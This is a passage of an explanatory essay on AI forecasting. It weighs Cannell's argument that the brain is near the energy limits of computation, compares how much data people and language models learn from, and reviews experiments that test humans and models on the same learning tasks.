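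DaemonicSigil objects that this confuses the energy that holds a bit in place with the energy the computer must lose. A device can protect a bit with a high energy barrier and then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Michael Frank, a low-energy computing researcher whose paper Cannell cites, makes the same point. Cannell replies that every conventional chip loses that energy, and that a device could get down to kT ln 2 only by running extremely slowly. DaemonicSigil accepts 1 eV as the right figure for current technology, so the factor of 50 reflects how engineers build chips today and may not limit future designs.

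The next step concerns wiring, which takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must spend the energy of a bit to pass the signal to the next. That gives about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre, in good agreement with real chips. A billion metres of wiring in the brain, which is 10^18 nanometres, carrying 10 bits per second, would then use

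10^18 × 10 × 10^-19 = 1 watt.

Levy and Calvert's estimate for long-distance communication in the cortex, 3.5 watts, is not far above this.

The tile model drew the strongest criticism. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes made a more practical objection, which the organiser reprinted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). If you raise the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire over 0.1 nanoseconds, it rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. Cannell's model treats that wire as 100,000 separate bits, each copied from the one before. Byrnes argues that the parts of the wire never held different values, so there was nothing to copy or erase.

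Another contestant, spxtr, found a real cable that uses less energy than the proposed minimum. Over 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable, a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses 906 milliwatts as heat. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the remaining 94 milliwatts could carry 160 billion bits per second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gives as the minimum for a wire, even with elaborate error correction. Such a cable couldn't fit inside a chip or a skull, so it doesn't show that nerves could use less energy, but it does show that physics sets no general minimum of the kind Cannell proposes.

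Ordinary electronics can explain why Cannell's figure matches real chips anyway. To send a bit, a chip has to charge the wire. A millimetre of thin wire has a capacitance of about 10^-13 farads, and charging it to 1 volt takes roughly 100 femtojoules. The energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at a tenth of a volt it would be about 1 femtojoule, well below his minimum for that voltage.

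Cannell's last step explains why synapses use the ions that Yudkowsky considered wasteful. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which multiplies an incoming signal by the synapse's strength and represents the result as an amount of electric charge. In the brain, ions carry this charge, and they cross the membrane partly at random, so a count of N ions varies by about √N. For 8-bit precision, a synapse must distinguish 256 levels, which requires about 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell's formula gives about 100,000, which he notes is close to estimates of how many ions actually cross the membrane. At roughly 0.1 eV per ion, 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

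The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus suggest an average of around 5 bits, which would need only about 1,000 carriers (32²), 64 times fewer than 8 bits would. Cannell defends the higher figure, arguing that learning needs more precision than using what one has learned, and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog either. DaemonicSigil calculated that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use less than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog version. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores its strength and updates it during learning, and that a digital circuit that did all of this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using about 1 eV plus about 10 eV for wiring. This is a fair answer for circuits that anyone knows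 how to build.

Cannell has more trouble with an objection, raised in the prize discussion, about what counts as computation. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but the gas isn't computing anything. Similarly, imitating every synapse could take far more computation than the brain usefully gets from them, and it might be possible to remove many neurons without much effect on how a person thinks. Cannell answered that this is a question about software, since people rate a chip by its FLOP/s even if a bad program wastes most of them. That answer is consistent, but it makes his claim much narrower, because the brain could be excellent hardware for running its own circuits even if those circuits are a wasteful way to think.

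Wiring and synapses together come to somewhere between 1 and 2 watts. Cannell assigns the brain 10 watts, half the usual figure, and concludes that it is "within an OOM or so" (an order of magnitude) of the limit for its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy, but he argues that it would overheat. His calculation treats the brain as cooling by radiation, and one critic pointed out that blood cools a brain and a heatsink cools a chip. Cannell replied that coolant also has to remove heat through a surface. Halving the brain's radius would cut its surface area to a quarter, but the heat from its wires only to half. They did not resolve this, and they also disagreed about the benefit of colder coolant. The critic calculated that, for a machine as warm as the brain, the temperature difference with liquid nitrogen would be about 100 times the difference with blood. Cannell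 doubted that colder surroundings could bring even a tenfold gain on Earth.

The prize organiser announced the result in July 2023. DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing the theory on a cable, each received $150, part of it from Cannell. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, was rewarding new technical arguments rather than deciding who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but by the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. Without that model, Cannell can still observe that brains and chips use similar amounts of energy on their wiring, but he no longer has an argument that a better design couldn't use less.

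### Which limit?

Much of the dispute comes from comparing the brain with different machines. When critics pressed him, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers that discard the energy of a bit each time they switch, as brains and all current chips do. Yudkowsky was referring to the Landauer limit, the thermodynamic limit at the brain's temperature. The brain could be half a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows and still be within a factor of ten of anything built from conventional parts.

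Cannell doubts that Yudkowsky meant the lower limit, because a machine with lossless wires would have no ions to pump, and biology could never have built one. That's a reasonable defence of evolution, but engineers have more materials to work with, and a forecaster needs to know how soon they could use them.

Chips could send signals as light. Cannell considers optical parts too bulky for most of a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of an electron. He cites a device that uses 5 picojoules per bit and beats ordinary wires only over distances of about 5 centimetres. Another participant in the debate cited a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, which describes a path to 1 femtojoule per bit. By Cannell's figures for wires, that would make light worthwhile beyond 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell thought that replacing every wire longer than 100 micrometres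 with light might give a twofold energy saving, since the short wires would remain.

Superconducting wires have no electrical resistance. DaemonicSigil notes that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, while Cannell calls them impractical for the foreseeable future. Cooling the chip would lower the minimum energy for erasing bits (the Landauer limit), but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as this saved, so any net saving would have to come from the wires.

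Reversible computers could go below the Landauer limit by avoiding erasure. They keep enough information to run each step backwards, and Riedel says a known method can convert any program to this form and make it only two or three times slower. Wolpert is unconvinced, because reusing the machine requires erasing what it stored, which would cancel the energy savings. Riedel replies to objections of this kind that most of the stored information is intermediate working, and that only the inputs and answers, which are far smaller, need erasing. Cannell accepts that reversible machines are possible but expects them to be large, slow and very sensitive to noise, and says hardly anyone is trying to build them. All three agree that current hardware is far from the point where this matters. Riedel estimates that today's chips lose thousands of kT per operation, so saving the last kT would make almost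 no difference.

### The room left for chips

Forethought estimates that chips could become about 200 times more efficient within the current technology and about 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient at the Landauer limit. The second figure assumes ten bit erasures per FLOP. At the limit, one joule is enough for 3×10^20 erasures, or 3×10^19 FLOP, while today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The ratio is 3×10^6, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

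The figure used for today's chips is slightly too high. Nvidia's B200 does 4.5×10^12 FLOP per joule at 8-bit precision, which would raise the answer to 6.8 orders of magnitude. The assumption of ten erasures matters much more. Forethought presents its result as a limit for irreversible computers, but ordinary logic gates discard information at nearly every step, and an 8-bit multiplier has a few hundred gates. At 300 erasures per multiplication, the limit falls to about 10^18 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement. If each gate also uses 1 eV to switch reliably, only a factor of about 2,000 is left, before counting energy for the wires.

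That is not far from the estimate for current technology. Forethought took its factor of 200 from Epoch AI. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Epoch AI's Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates that efficiency could improve 50-fold to 1,000-fold. (CMOS is the standard way of building transistors into chips.) Cannell is more pessimistic. He estimates that 2021 processors were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, and cites a model in which the last generation of such chips is only about three times as efficient. If the 200-fold gain applied to the B200, chips would reach 9×10^14 FLOP per joule, 18 times the central estimate for the brain. But if the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^17 FLOP/s, those chips would still be less than a fifth as efficient as the brain.

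Other ways of counting give much larger gaps. Chicago Booth describes a study that estimates the minimum energy for one token at 3.4×10^-20 joules and finds that today's chips use about 50 quintillion times as much. The researchers treated a token as 12 bits and multiplied by the Landauer limit. The result includes the energy needed to erase the 12 bits of the answer but not the energy for the billions of operations that a language model performs to choose it, so it is a poor guide to how far chips can improve.

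### From an efficient brain to slow progress

Cannell wanted to know how close the brain is to the limit because he thought the answer would determine how AI develops. He argued that human-level AI means hardware on a par with the brain. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, chips could still improve by six orders of magnitude after matching it. That would take perhaps two decades at current rates, though AI systems that design better chips might make it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, human-level AI would first become feasible near the end of hardware progress and would improve slowly afterwards.

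The inference fails if AI can match people before chips match the brain's efficiency. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so developers need not wait for more efficient chips. In the prize discussion, Byrnes pointed out that a human-level machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. Such a machine could appear while chips still had plenty of room to improve. Its owners could also build a bigger one, and another critic, habryka, suggested a brain the size of a factory. The commenter Vaniver made a similar point about flight, noting that a jet is faster than a bird and carries passengers, even though the bird may fly further per calorie.

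Cannell conceded that energy wouldn't hold back early human-level AI, but said that the supply of chips would. He also calculated that the whole world's power, which he put at 5 terawatts, could run 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. He meant this as a limit, but it is more than the number of workers in the United States.

Better algorithms can improve AI even if chips never become more efficient, and Forethought estimates that software has about 12 orders of magnitude of room to improve. Cannell replies that evolution had time to produce an efficient way of learning as well as efficient neurons. He cites his early prediction that AI would advance mainly through larger neural networks and more training, and calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative". It is much weaker than the argument about energy, because animals benefit from every joule their brains save, but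 evolution never selected people for how well they do physics or write programs.

He was mainly arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly better than people rewrites its own code and becomes many orders of magnitude more capable within hours or days, on the hardware it started with. Limits on hardware make this less likely, because any part of the gain that depends on more computation has to wait until more chips are made. Epoch AI reports that chip sales, measured in computing power, grow 2.5-fold a year, so they take about two and a half years to grow tenfold. At that rate, a gain of many orders of magnitude within days would have to come from better algorithms.

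The limits are too many years away to support Cannell's conclusion. If the energy efficiency of chips doubles every three years, a 200-fold improvement would take about 23 years, so conventional chips would keep improving until the late 2040s. They would reach the limit sooner if AI sped up chip design, but then AI would gain two orders of magnitude in efficiency within a few years, which is the kind of rapid improvement Cannell expected the limit to prevent.

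## Counting the data a person learns from

Even if chips matched the brain's energy efficiency, language models would still train on far more text than anyone could read. There is no record of how much data a person learns from, so a forecaster has to choose which senses to count, in what units and up to what age. Depending on these choices, a model trains on anywhere from less data than a person to a million times as much.

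### Words heard and read

A common starting point is a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. They gave 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area a small recorder that the child wore in a pocket all day, and used software to estimate how many adult words it picked up. Children aged 2 to 48 months heard an average of about 12,300 adult words in a 12-hour day, or 4.5 million a year. Children whose mothers had a degree heard 24% more than the rest. The average didn't rise as children got older, which gives some support for extending it to children over four.

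The recorder picked up any adult speaking clearly nearby, whether or not they were talking to the child. The count left out television, other children and people talking over each other. In *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dupoux assumed that 62% to 64% of the speech an infant hears is addressed to the infant. Counting only that speech would reduce the total from 4.5 million words a year to about 2.8 million.

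BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, based its word limit on the recordings. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from Gilkerson and colleagues, multiplied by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up to 100 million. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts a child's exposure at less than 100 million words by age 13. The limit still applies in the current competition, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

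The convention is higher than the total for an average child, who would hear about 58 million words by age 13 at the Denver rate. It isn't an upper limit, though. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, and the top of that range comes to 156 million words by age 13, not counting reading.

Counting up to adulthood adds more years and a lot more reading. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, about twice the hourly rate in the Denver recordings. Over 18 years with 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words, in line with his figure of 200 million tokens. The total depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), a person hears 142 million words in 18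 years at 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, but only 32 million at 600 words an hour for eight hours a day. Published rates range from 600 to 3,000 words an hour, depending on social class and on whether overheard speech counts.

Frank counts books separately. Someone who reads two or three a week, at 100,000 words each, adds roughly 10 million words a year. He estimates that a 20-year-old who has read at this rate for 10 to 15 years may have taken in 400 million words in total, while one who grew up with little talk and no books may have heard only 30 million.

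The true figure for a young child is unlikely to be far above these estimates. *AI Learning Efficiency* considers a child who hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a rate its author calls "ludicrously high". Even that child would have heard only 105 million words by the age of four.

### Comparing words with training sets

Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. Companies rarely publish training token counts for their most advanced closed models.

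A training set of 15 to 40 trillion tokens is 150,000 to 400,000 times as large as BabyLM's 100 million words, if each token counts as one word. Tokens are a little shorter than words, so converting them would lower the ratio by perhaps a quarter, which hardly matters here. Patel's ratio is higher, "close to a million fold", even though he assumes a person learns from 200 million words, twice BabyLM's figure. His ratio implies a training set of about 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range for frontier models but well above any of the published figures.

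In 2023, Frank estimated that language models such as GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on a trillion, received four or five orders of magnitude more language data than children and at least three more than the most literate adults. Training sets have since grown to between 38,000 and 100,000 times the 400 million words he attributed to an avid reader. People's exposure to language hasn't changed, so a ratio of this kind should be reported with its date.

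Repetition complicates the count. BabyLM limits the dataset to 100 million words, but a model may go through it ten times, so counting exposures instead of distinct text raises the total up to tenfold, to a billion words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) objects that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers had earlier defended repetition on the grounds that people can keep learning from their memories, but the paper says the organisers never justified this claim. Repetition makes less difference to the count for the largest models, because developers with plenty of text usually find it cheaper to add new text than to repeat the old.

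A word count also gives every word equal weight. Bazin and colleagues point out that a parent's words may teach a child more than words from a television, because they often come with gestures or a shared look at some object. They also find no agreement on how much of a childlike dataset should be speech. Transcribed speech makes up 58% of the official corpus from the second BabyLM challenge but only about 19% of the data the winning team used, though both datasets count as a child's worth of words.

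### Counting what the senses take in

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes (80 bits) per second. Multiplying these gives

2×10^6 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15×10^15 bytes,

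or 1,150 terabytes. A language model that reads 10 trillion tokens, stored at 2 bytes each, takes in 20 terabytes. By this count, the four-year-old has seen over 50 times as much data as the model has read.

LeCun's rate per fibre is too high. In 2006, Koch and colleagues recorded signals from nerve cells in guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye, with about a million fibres, sends the brain around 10 million bits per second. That is about 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see much of the same scene, so adding their rates together would count some information twice. As a rough allowance, the second eye adds 20% to the information from the first.

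| | LeCun's 2024 slides | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Fibres, after allowing for overlap | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Total bytes per second | 20 million | 1.5 million |
| Visual data by age 4 | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes |
| Visual data by age 12 | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Age-12 total compared with 40 trillion tokens (80 terabytes) | 50 times as much | 4 times as much |

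The totals for age 12 assume 200 million waking seconds. The correction depends on guinea pigs being a fair guide to people, but LeCun has also used a figure close to the corrected one. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his estimate that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second, or roughly 10^14 bytes by age four. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports the same comparison, in which the child and the model are about even because all the text on the internet also comes to about 10^14 bytes. Reading that text would take a person 400,000 years.

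### Why raw bits mislead

Bits measure how much a channel carries, but a learner may not get much out of them. On the corrected estimate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 90 megabytes, and nearly all of it repeats the first second. The retina removes some of this repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, but it can't remove the repetition that comes from seeing the same bedroom every day.

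Text is repetitive too. A token takes up 16 bits in storage but contains only about 4 bits of information, if English carries roughly one bit per letter and a token is about four letters long. Counting only that information reduces the 40 trillion tokens from 80 terabytes to 20, which makes the 12-year-old's visual data 15 times as large as the text instead of four times. A consistent comparison would also remove the long-term repetition from the child's visual data, and nobody has a good estimate of how much would be left.

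Counting in tokens gives a much smaller total. Patel puts all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He doesn't show the calculation, but 100 billion tokens spread over 18 years of waking life is about 260 per second. An AI model that accepts images might use that many tokens to represent a single picture. At 16 bits per token, the corrected estimate for the optic nerve is 750,000 tokens per second, almost 3,000 times as many. The two figures for the same eyes differ because a model's image tokens keep a summary of the scene, while the nerve estimate includes every detail.

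A comparison that counts a child's visual input should also count a model's. LeCun's comparison leaves out the images, audio and video that many current models train on in addition to text. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 56,000 hours. A model trained on a million hours of video would have had about 18 times as many hours of visual input, though it couldn't have moved around or touched anything in the scene.

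### People who cannot see or hear

Patel answers the sensory argument by saying that blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He cites no study, but the basic observation is hard to dispute, because people born blind become lawyers, programmers and musicians. They do so without the visual data that a sighted child receives by age 12, which is 300 terabytes on the corrected estimate, so general intelligence can't depend on that data.

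A deaf child who signs takes in language only while looking at the person signing, and so sees much less of other people's conversations than a hearing child overhears. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading get far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent adults. That would put the amount of language a person needs towards the lower end of the estimates. He doesn't say how many fewer, though, and a deaf adult who reads a lot could make up much of the difference.

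Deafblind people lack both main channels, sight and hearing. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost both at 19 months, began to learn words by touch when she was six, and later earned a degree from Radcliffe College. Her case doesn't show what someone could learn without ever seeing or hearing, because she had ordinary experience before she lost them. People deafblind from birth are rare, and the cause often affects the brain too, so the evidence about them is much more limited.

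These cases show that no single sense is necessary, but sight may still teach sighted people a great deal. A blind child can learn the shape of a chair by touch, and can learn about clouds from people who have seen them. The senses may substitute for one another, so that a child needs plenty of experience of the world but can get it through different senses. If so, a text-only model lacks the sensory experience that every person learns from.

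The argument also depends on how much data the other senses carry, and informal guesses vary widely. If vision makes up 99% of the total, a blind 12-year-old has received about 3 terabytes, and a model that reads 40 trillion tokens has taken in 27 times as much. If the other senses together carry as much as vision, the blind child has received 300 terabytes, which is still more than the model. Better measurements of touch and the sense of bodily movement would narrow this range, but researchers would still have to decide which bits are useful.

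### The range of ratios

The table compares a text training set of 15 to 40 trillion tokens with the data a person learns from, under each set of choices. No row includes what a person inherits through the genome.

| What counts as the person's data | Person's total | Size of the training set by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in a home with little talk, to age 20 | 30 million words | 500,000 to 1.3 million times as large |
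| BabyLM's rounded-up budget, to age 13 | 100 million words | 150,000 to 400,000 times |
| Patel's count of words heard and read, to adulthood | 200 million words | 75,000 to 200,000 times |
| Speech and heavy reading, to age 20 | 400 million words | 38,000 to 100,000 times |
| All senses, in tokens, to adulthood | 100 billion tokens | 150 to 400 times |
| Vision, in bits at the optic nerve, to age 12 | 300 terabytes | A tenth to a quarter of the size |

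The four language rows differ by a factor of about 35, depending on the person's age, how much speech they hear, how much they read and which training set is used. Counting sensory data instead of words changes the result much more. A forecaster who wants to know how much less text a language model could learn from should use the language rows, where the gap is roughly 40,000 to a million. The claim that there is no gap rests on the last row, which treats a bit from the eye as equal to a bit of text, even though children born blind learn to talk and reason without any data from the eye.

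## Testing people and machines on the same learning problem

To find out how much a language model could learn from the amount of text a person encounters, researchers have to give people and machines the same material, or the same amount of it, and compare how much each learns. The existing gap in text doesn't measure this, because developers had plenty of text and little reason to use less.

### What the learner already knew

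The most common mistake in these comparisons is to compare an experienced person with an untrained network. For example, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. A post on the forum LessWrong, written partly in response to Byrnes, argues that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The post makes the same point about StarCraft II, a strategy video game. A person can become competitive at it in well under a year, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of recorded human play and then played against itself for 13,300 years. AlphaStar had to learn everything from the game, including much that the person already knew about armies, maps and opponents.

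A comparison between a person and a machine is misleading if it ignores what either had learned before measurement began. If the person's hours are counted from the first driving lesson and the machine's from random parameters, the comparison leaves out 18 years of the person's experience. Leaving out the machine's earlier training makes the machine look too efficient. A trained language model can often pick up a new notation from one example, but it has already been trained on trillions of tokens.

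Byrnes replied that the brain keeps its advantage even when the comparison includes earlier experience. Nobody can take a general learning program, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then turn it into a competent driver with 30 hours in a car. If anyone could, he argues, they would have done so, because it would be far easier than Waymo's and Tesla's approaches. This is a reasonable argument that a gap remains, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. Controlled experiments can measure it, at least for narrow skills.

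### Grammar from a child's share of words

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Its models start from random parameters, which avoids the usual mistake of ignoring a model's earlier training. Entrants may use up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

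Most of the winning teams changed the network or the task it trains on. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, let each layer draw on a mixture of all earlier layers. Another successful entry that year recombined sentences from the training text into new examples, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word, as GPT models do, and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, as Google's BERT does. Many teams tried giving the model simple text before difficult text, much as adults teach children to read, but this rarely helped. The Transmitter describes one exception, in which a team hid only nouns and verbs at first and hid other kinds of words later.

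On common grammar, the best models come close to people. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The usual human baseline, about 89%, is the average score of only 20 people, who judged 335 pairs each. Their combined answers scored 96%, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the more accurate baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained its Llama models of that size on trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as much text as those entries used.

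The models do much worse on rarer constructions, which linguists have long used to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process syntax much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words. A child therefore learns more of this kind of grammar than the models do from the same amount of language.

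They also learn little about the world. In the 2024 round, the best score on a test of basic world knowledge was 58.4%, where guessing would get 50%, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. In 2025, all the entries fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. Part of this gap may exist because the models learn only from text, while children also handle objects and talk with other people.

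The researchers disagree about what to conclude. Wilcox (2025), an article by the competition's organisers, concludes that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that a child plausibly could. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, partly because GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They argue that the kind of text should matter if the models learn as children do.

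The data gap between people and models depends heavily on the skill, which is useful to know when forecasting. A model can learn most of a language's common grammar from about as many words as a person hears. No one has trained a model to learn broad knowledge or reasoning from so little text, and those are the skills that matter for most jobs.

Recent rounds of the BabyLM challenge have brought only modest progress. In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, so the organisers limited 2025 entries to ten passes over the text. GPT-BERT, retrained under this limit as a baseline, scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry. In the 10-million-word track, a model that focused its training on the words it predicted least accurately beat GPT-BERT by one point. A new track let entrants use a larger model as a teacher,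 but this worked less well than ordinary training on text. The fourth round, in 2026, adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and allows pictures and feedback from a teacher model in the main tracks, according to BabyLM (2026).

### Video from a child's head camera

Other researchers have trained models on what a child sees as well as hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered only about 1% of the child's waking life. They transcribed the speech into 37,500 utterances and trained a network to match each utterance to the video frames from the same moment.

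The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and had it pick the matching picture from four. It chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67% on the same test. So the network learned the meanings of some everyday words from a small sample of one child's experience, with no built-in knowledge of language.

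The test covered only 22 words, though, and the pictures came from the same child's videos. With photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, the network's accuracy fell to about 35%. The network also learned from transcripts, so unlike a baby, it didn't have to pick out words from a stream of sound. A typical two-year-old says a few hundred words and recognises objects in other people's houses, but has had about 100 times as much experience as the network.

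Researchers at Meta, Stanford and other institutions have since set a harder test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, which uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by babies and toddlers. Current methods did much worse on this footage than on curated datasets, according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report. Real footage is full of blurred frames, and adults often talk about things that aren't in view. The report also describes a newer kind of model, tested this year by the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank and his team, that is better at learning how objects move and what causes what. Babies evidently learn more from this kind of experience than current methods do, though the experiments don't yet measure how much more.

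### New facts

Experimenters can also compare people with trained language models by teaching both something new. There are two main ways to teach a model. Fine-tuning continues its training on the new material, which permanently changes its parameters. Experimenters can instead put the material in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model can then use the material without any change to its parameters, but loses it when the conversation ends.

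Han and McClelland compared both methods with human learning in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025). They made up rankings of Albert Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by skill at chess. The people and the models already knew the names but had no reason to expect the ranking. Seventy-two people answered eight true-or-false questions about neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln was better than Presley, and saw the correct answer each time. They went through the set 20 times. The researchers fine-tuned three models, each with about 70 billion parameters, on the same questions.

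People needed about ten repetitions to get more than 90% right, and the fine-tuned models needed 35. When the researchers put the questions and answers in the prompt instead, the same models passed 90% within two repetitions. The fine-tuning figure depends on the training settings the researchers chose, so the 3.5-fold gap between models and people won't hold in every case.

The bigger difference appeared when the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. People averaged 86% to 90% correct, depending on the ranking, while the fine-tuned models averaged 73% to 79%. The models had perfect scores on the questions they had practised but scored at chance when the names came in the opposite order. For example, a model that had learned that Lincoln was better than Presley couldn't reliably answer whether Presley was worse than Lincoln. Models that learned from the prompt did better than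 the fine-tuned ones but worse than people.

Many people did well because they worked out the whole ranking while learning, though nobody had told them to. Those who kept a ranking in mind scored about ten percentage points higher than those who didn't. When the researchers gave one of the models the complete ranking as a single line in the prompt, it answered almost perfectly, which shows that it could use a ranking it hadn't put together itself.

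The comparison slightly favors people, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the original questions well enough but didn't have to exclude any models. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models that reason at length before answering might well write out the ranking unprompted, although the older ones fell short even when told to reason step by step.

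A model can learn quickly from a prompt, but only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the BabyLM models by prompting alone, but kept fine-tuning them for each task because they concluded that a model trained on so little text doesn't reliably develop the ability to learn from a prompt. They cite evidence that the parts of a network this ability depends on develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 25 to 50 times BabyLM's larger word limit, and several times more than a model reads in ten passes. Counting only the two repetitions in the prompt therefore leaves out the training that made such fast learning possible.

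### Unfamiliar video games

Video games are useful for these comparisons because the experimenter can measure exactly how much each player has practised. They also show how much people rely on what they already know. Rachit Dubey and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, monsters, a key and a door. New players finished it in under two minutes. The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept its rules:

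- They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, or added extra blocks as distractions.
- They covered the background with patterns that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- They made things that worked the same way look different.
- They turned the whole game on its side, so that gravity no longer seemed to pull downwards.

Several of these changes slowed people down considerably on their own. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took more than 20 minutes and moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. A learning program that explored by seeking out surprises played a smaller version of the game. Most of the changes hardly affected it because it had never used those clues. It slowed down only when similar things looked different.

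Most of the players' speed therefore came from knowledge they already had, at least in this game. But even in the hardest version, players could still see shapes, navigate a space and expect objects to stay where they were, so the experiment doesn't show that people without such knowledge would learn no faster than machines.

EfficientZero V2, published by Shengjie Wang and colleagues in 2024, has some of the best results among programs that start without such knowledge. The standard test gives a program 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. The human scores come from a professional games tester who also practised each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 scored a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the games.

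The program beat the tester in only 15 of the 26 games, though those averages make it sound better than people in general. A few games with enormous scores pull up the mean. The program did badly in some games where the player has to explore for a long time before earning any points. Guessing that a key opens a door helps most in these games.

EfficientZero V2 learns so much from two hours of play because it uses model-based reinforcement learning. It learns to predict how the game will respond, tries out moves in those predictions and goes back over its earlier play. Byrnes thinks a fair comparison with people must include this extra practice. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which played 40 million games against itself. He says that even if 100 real games were enough to learn the rules, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how it learned. People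 also rehearse in their heads, but they take in little new information while doing so.

Which number a forecaster should use depends on what is in short supply. If a robot company has plenty of computing power but can collect only a few hours of real experience, the forecaster should use the two hours. A forecast of the total computation that learning needs has to include the imagined practice as well.

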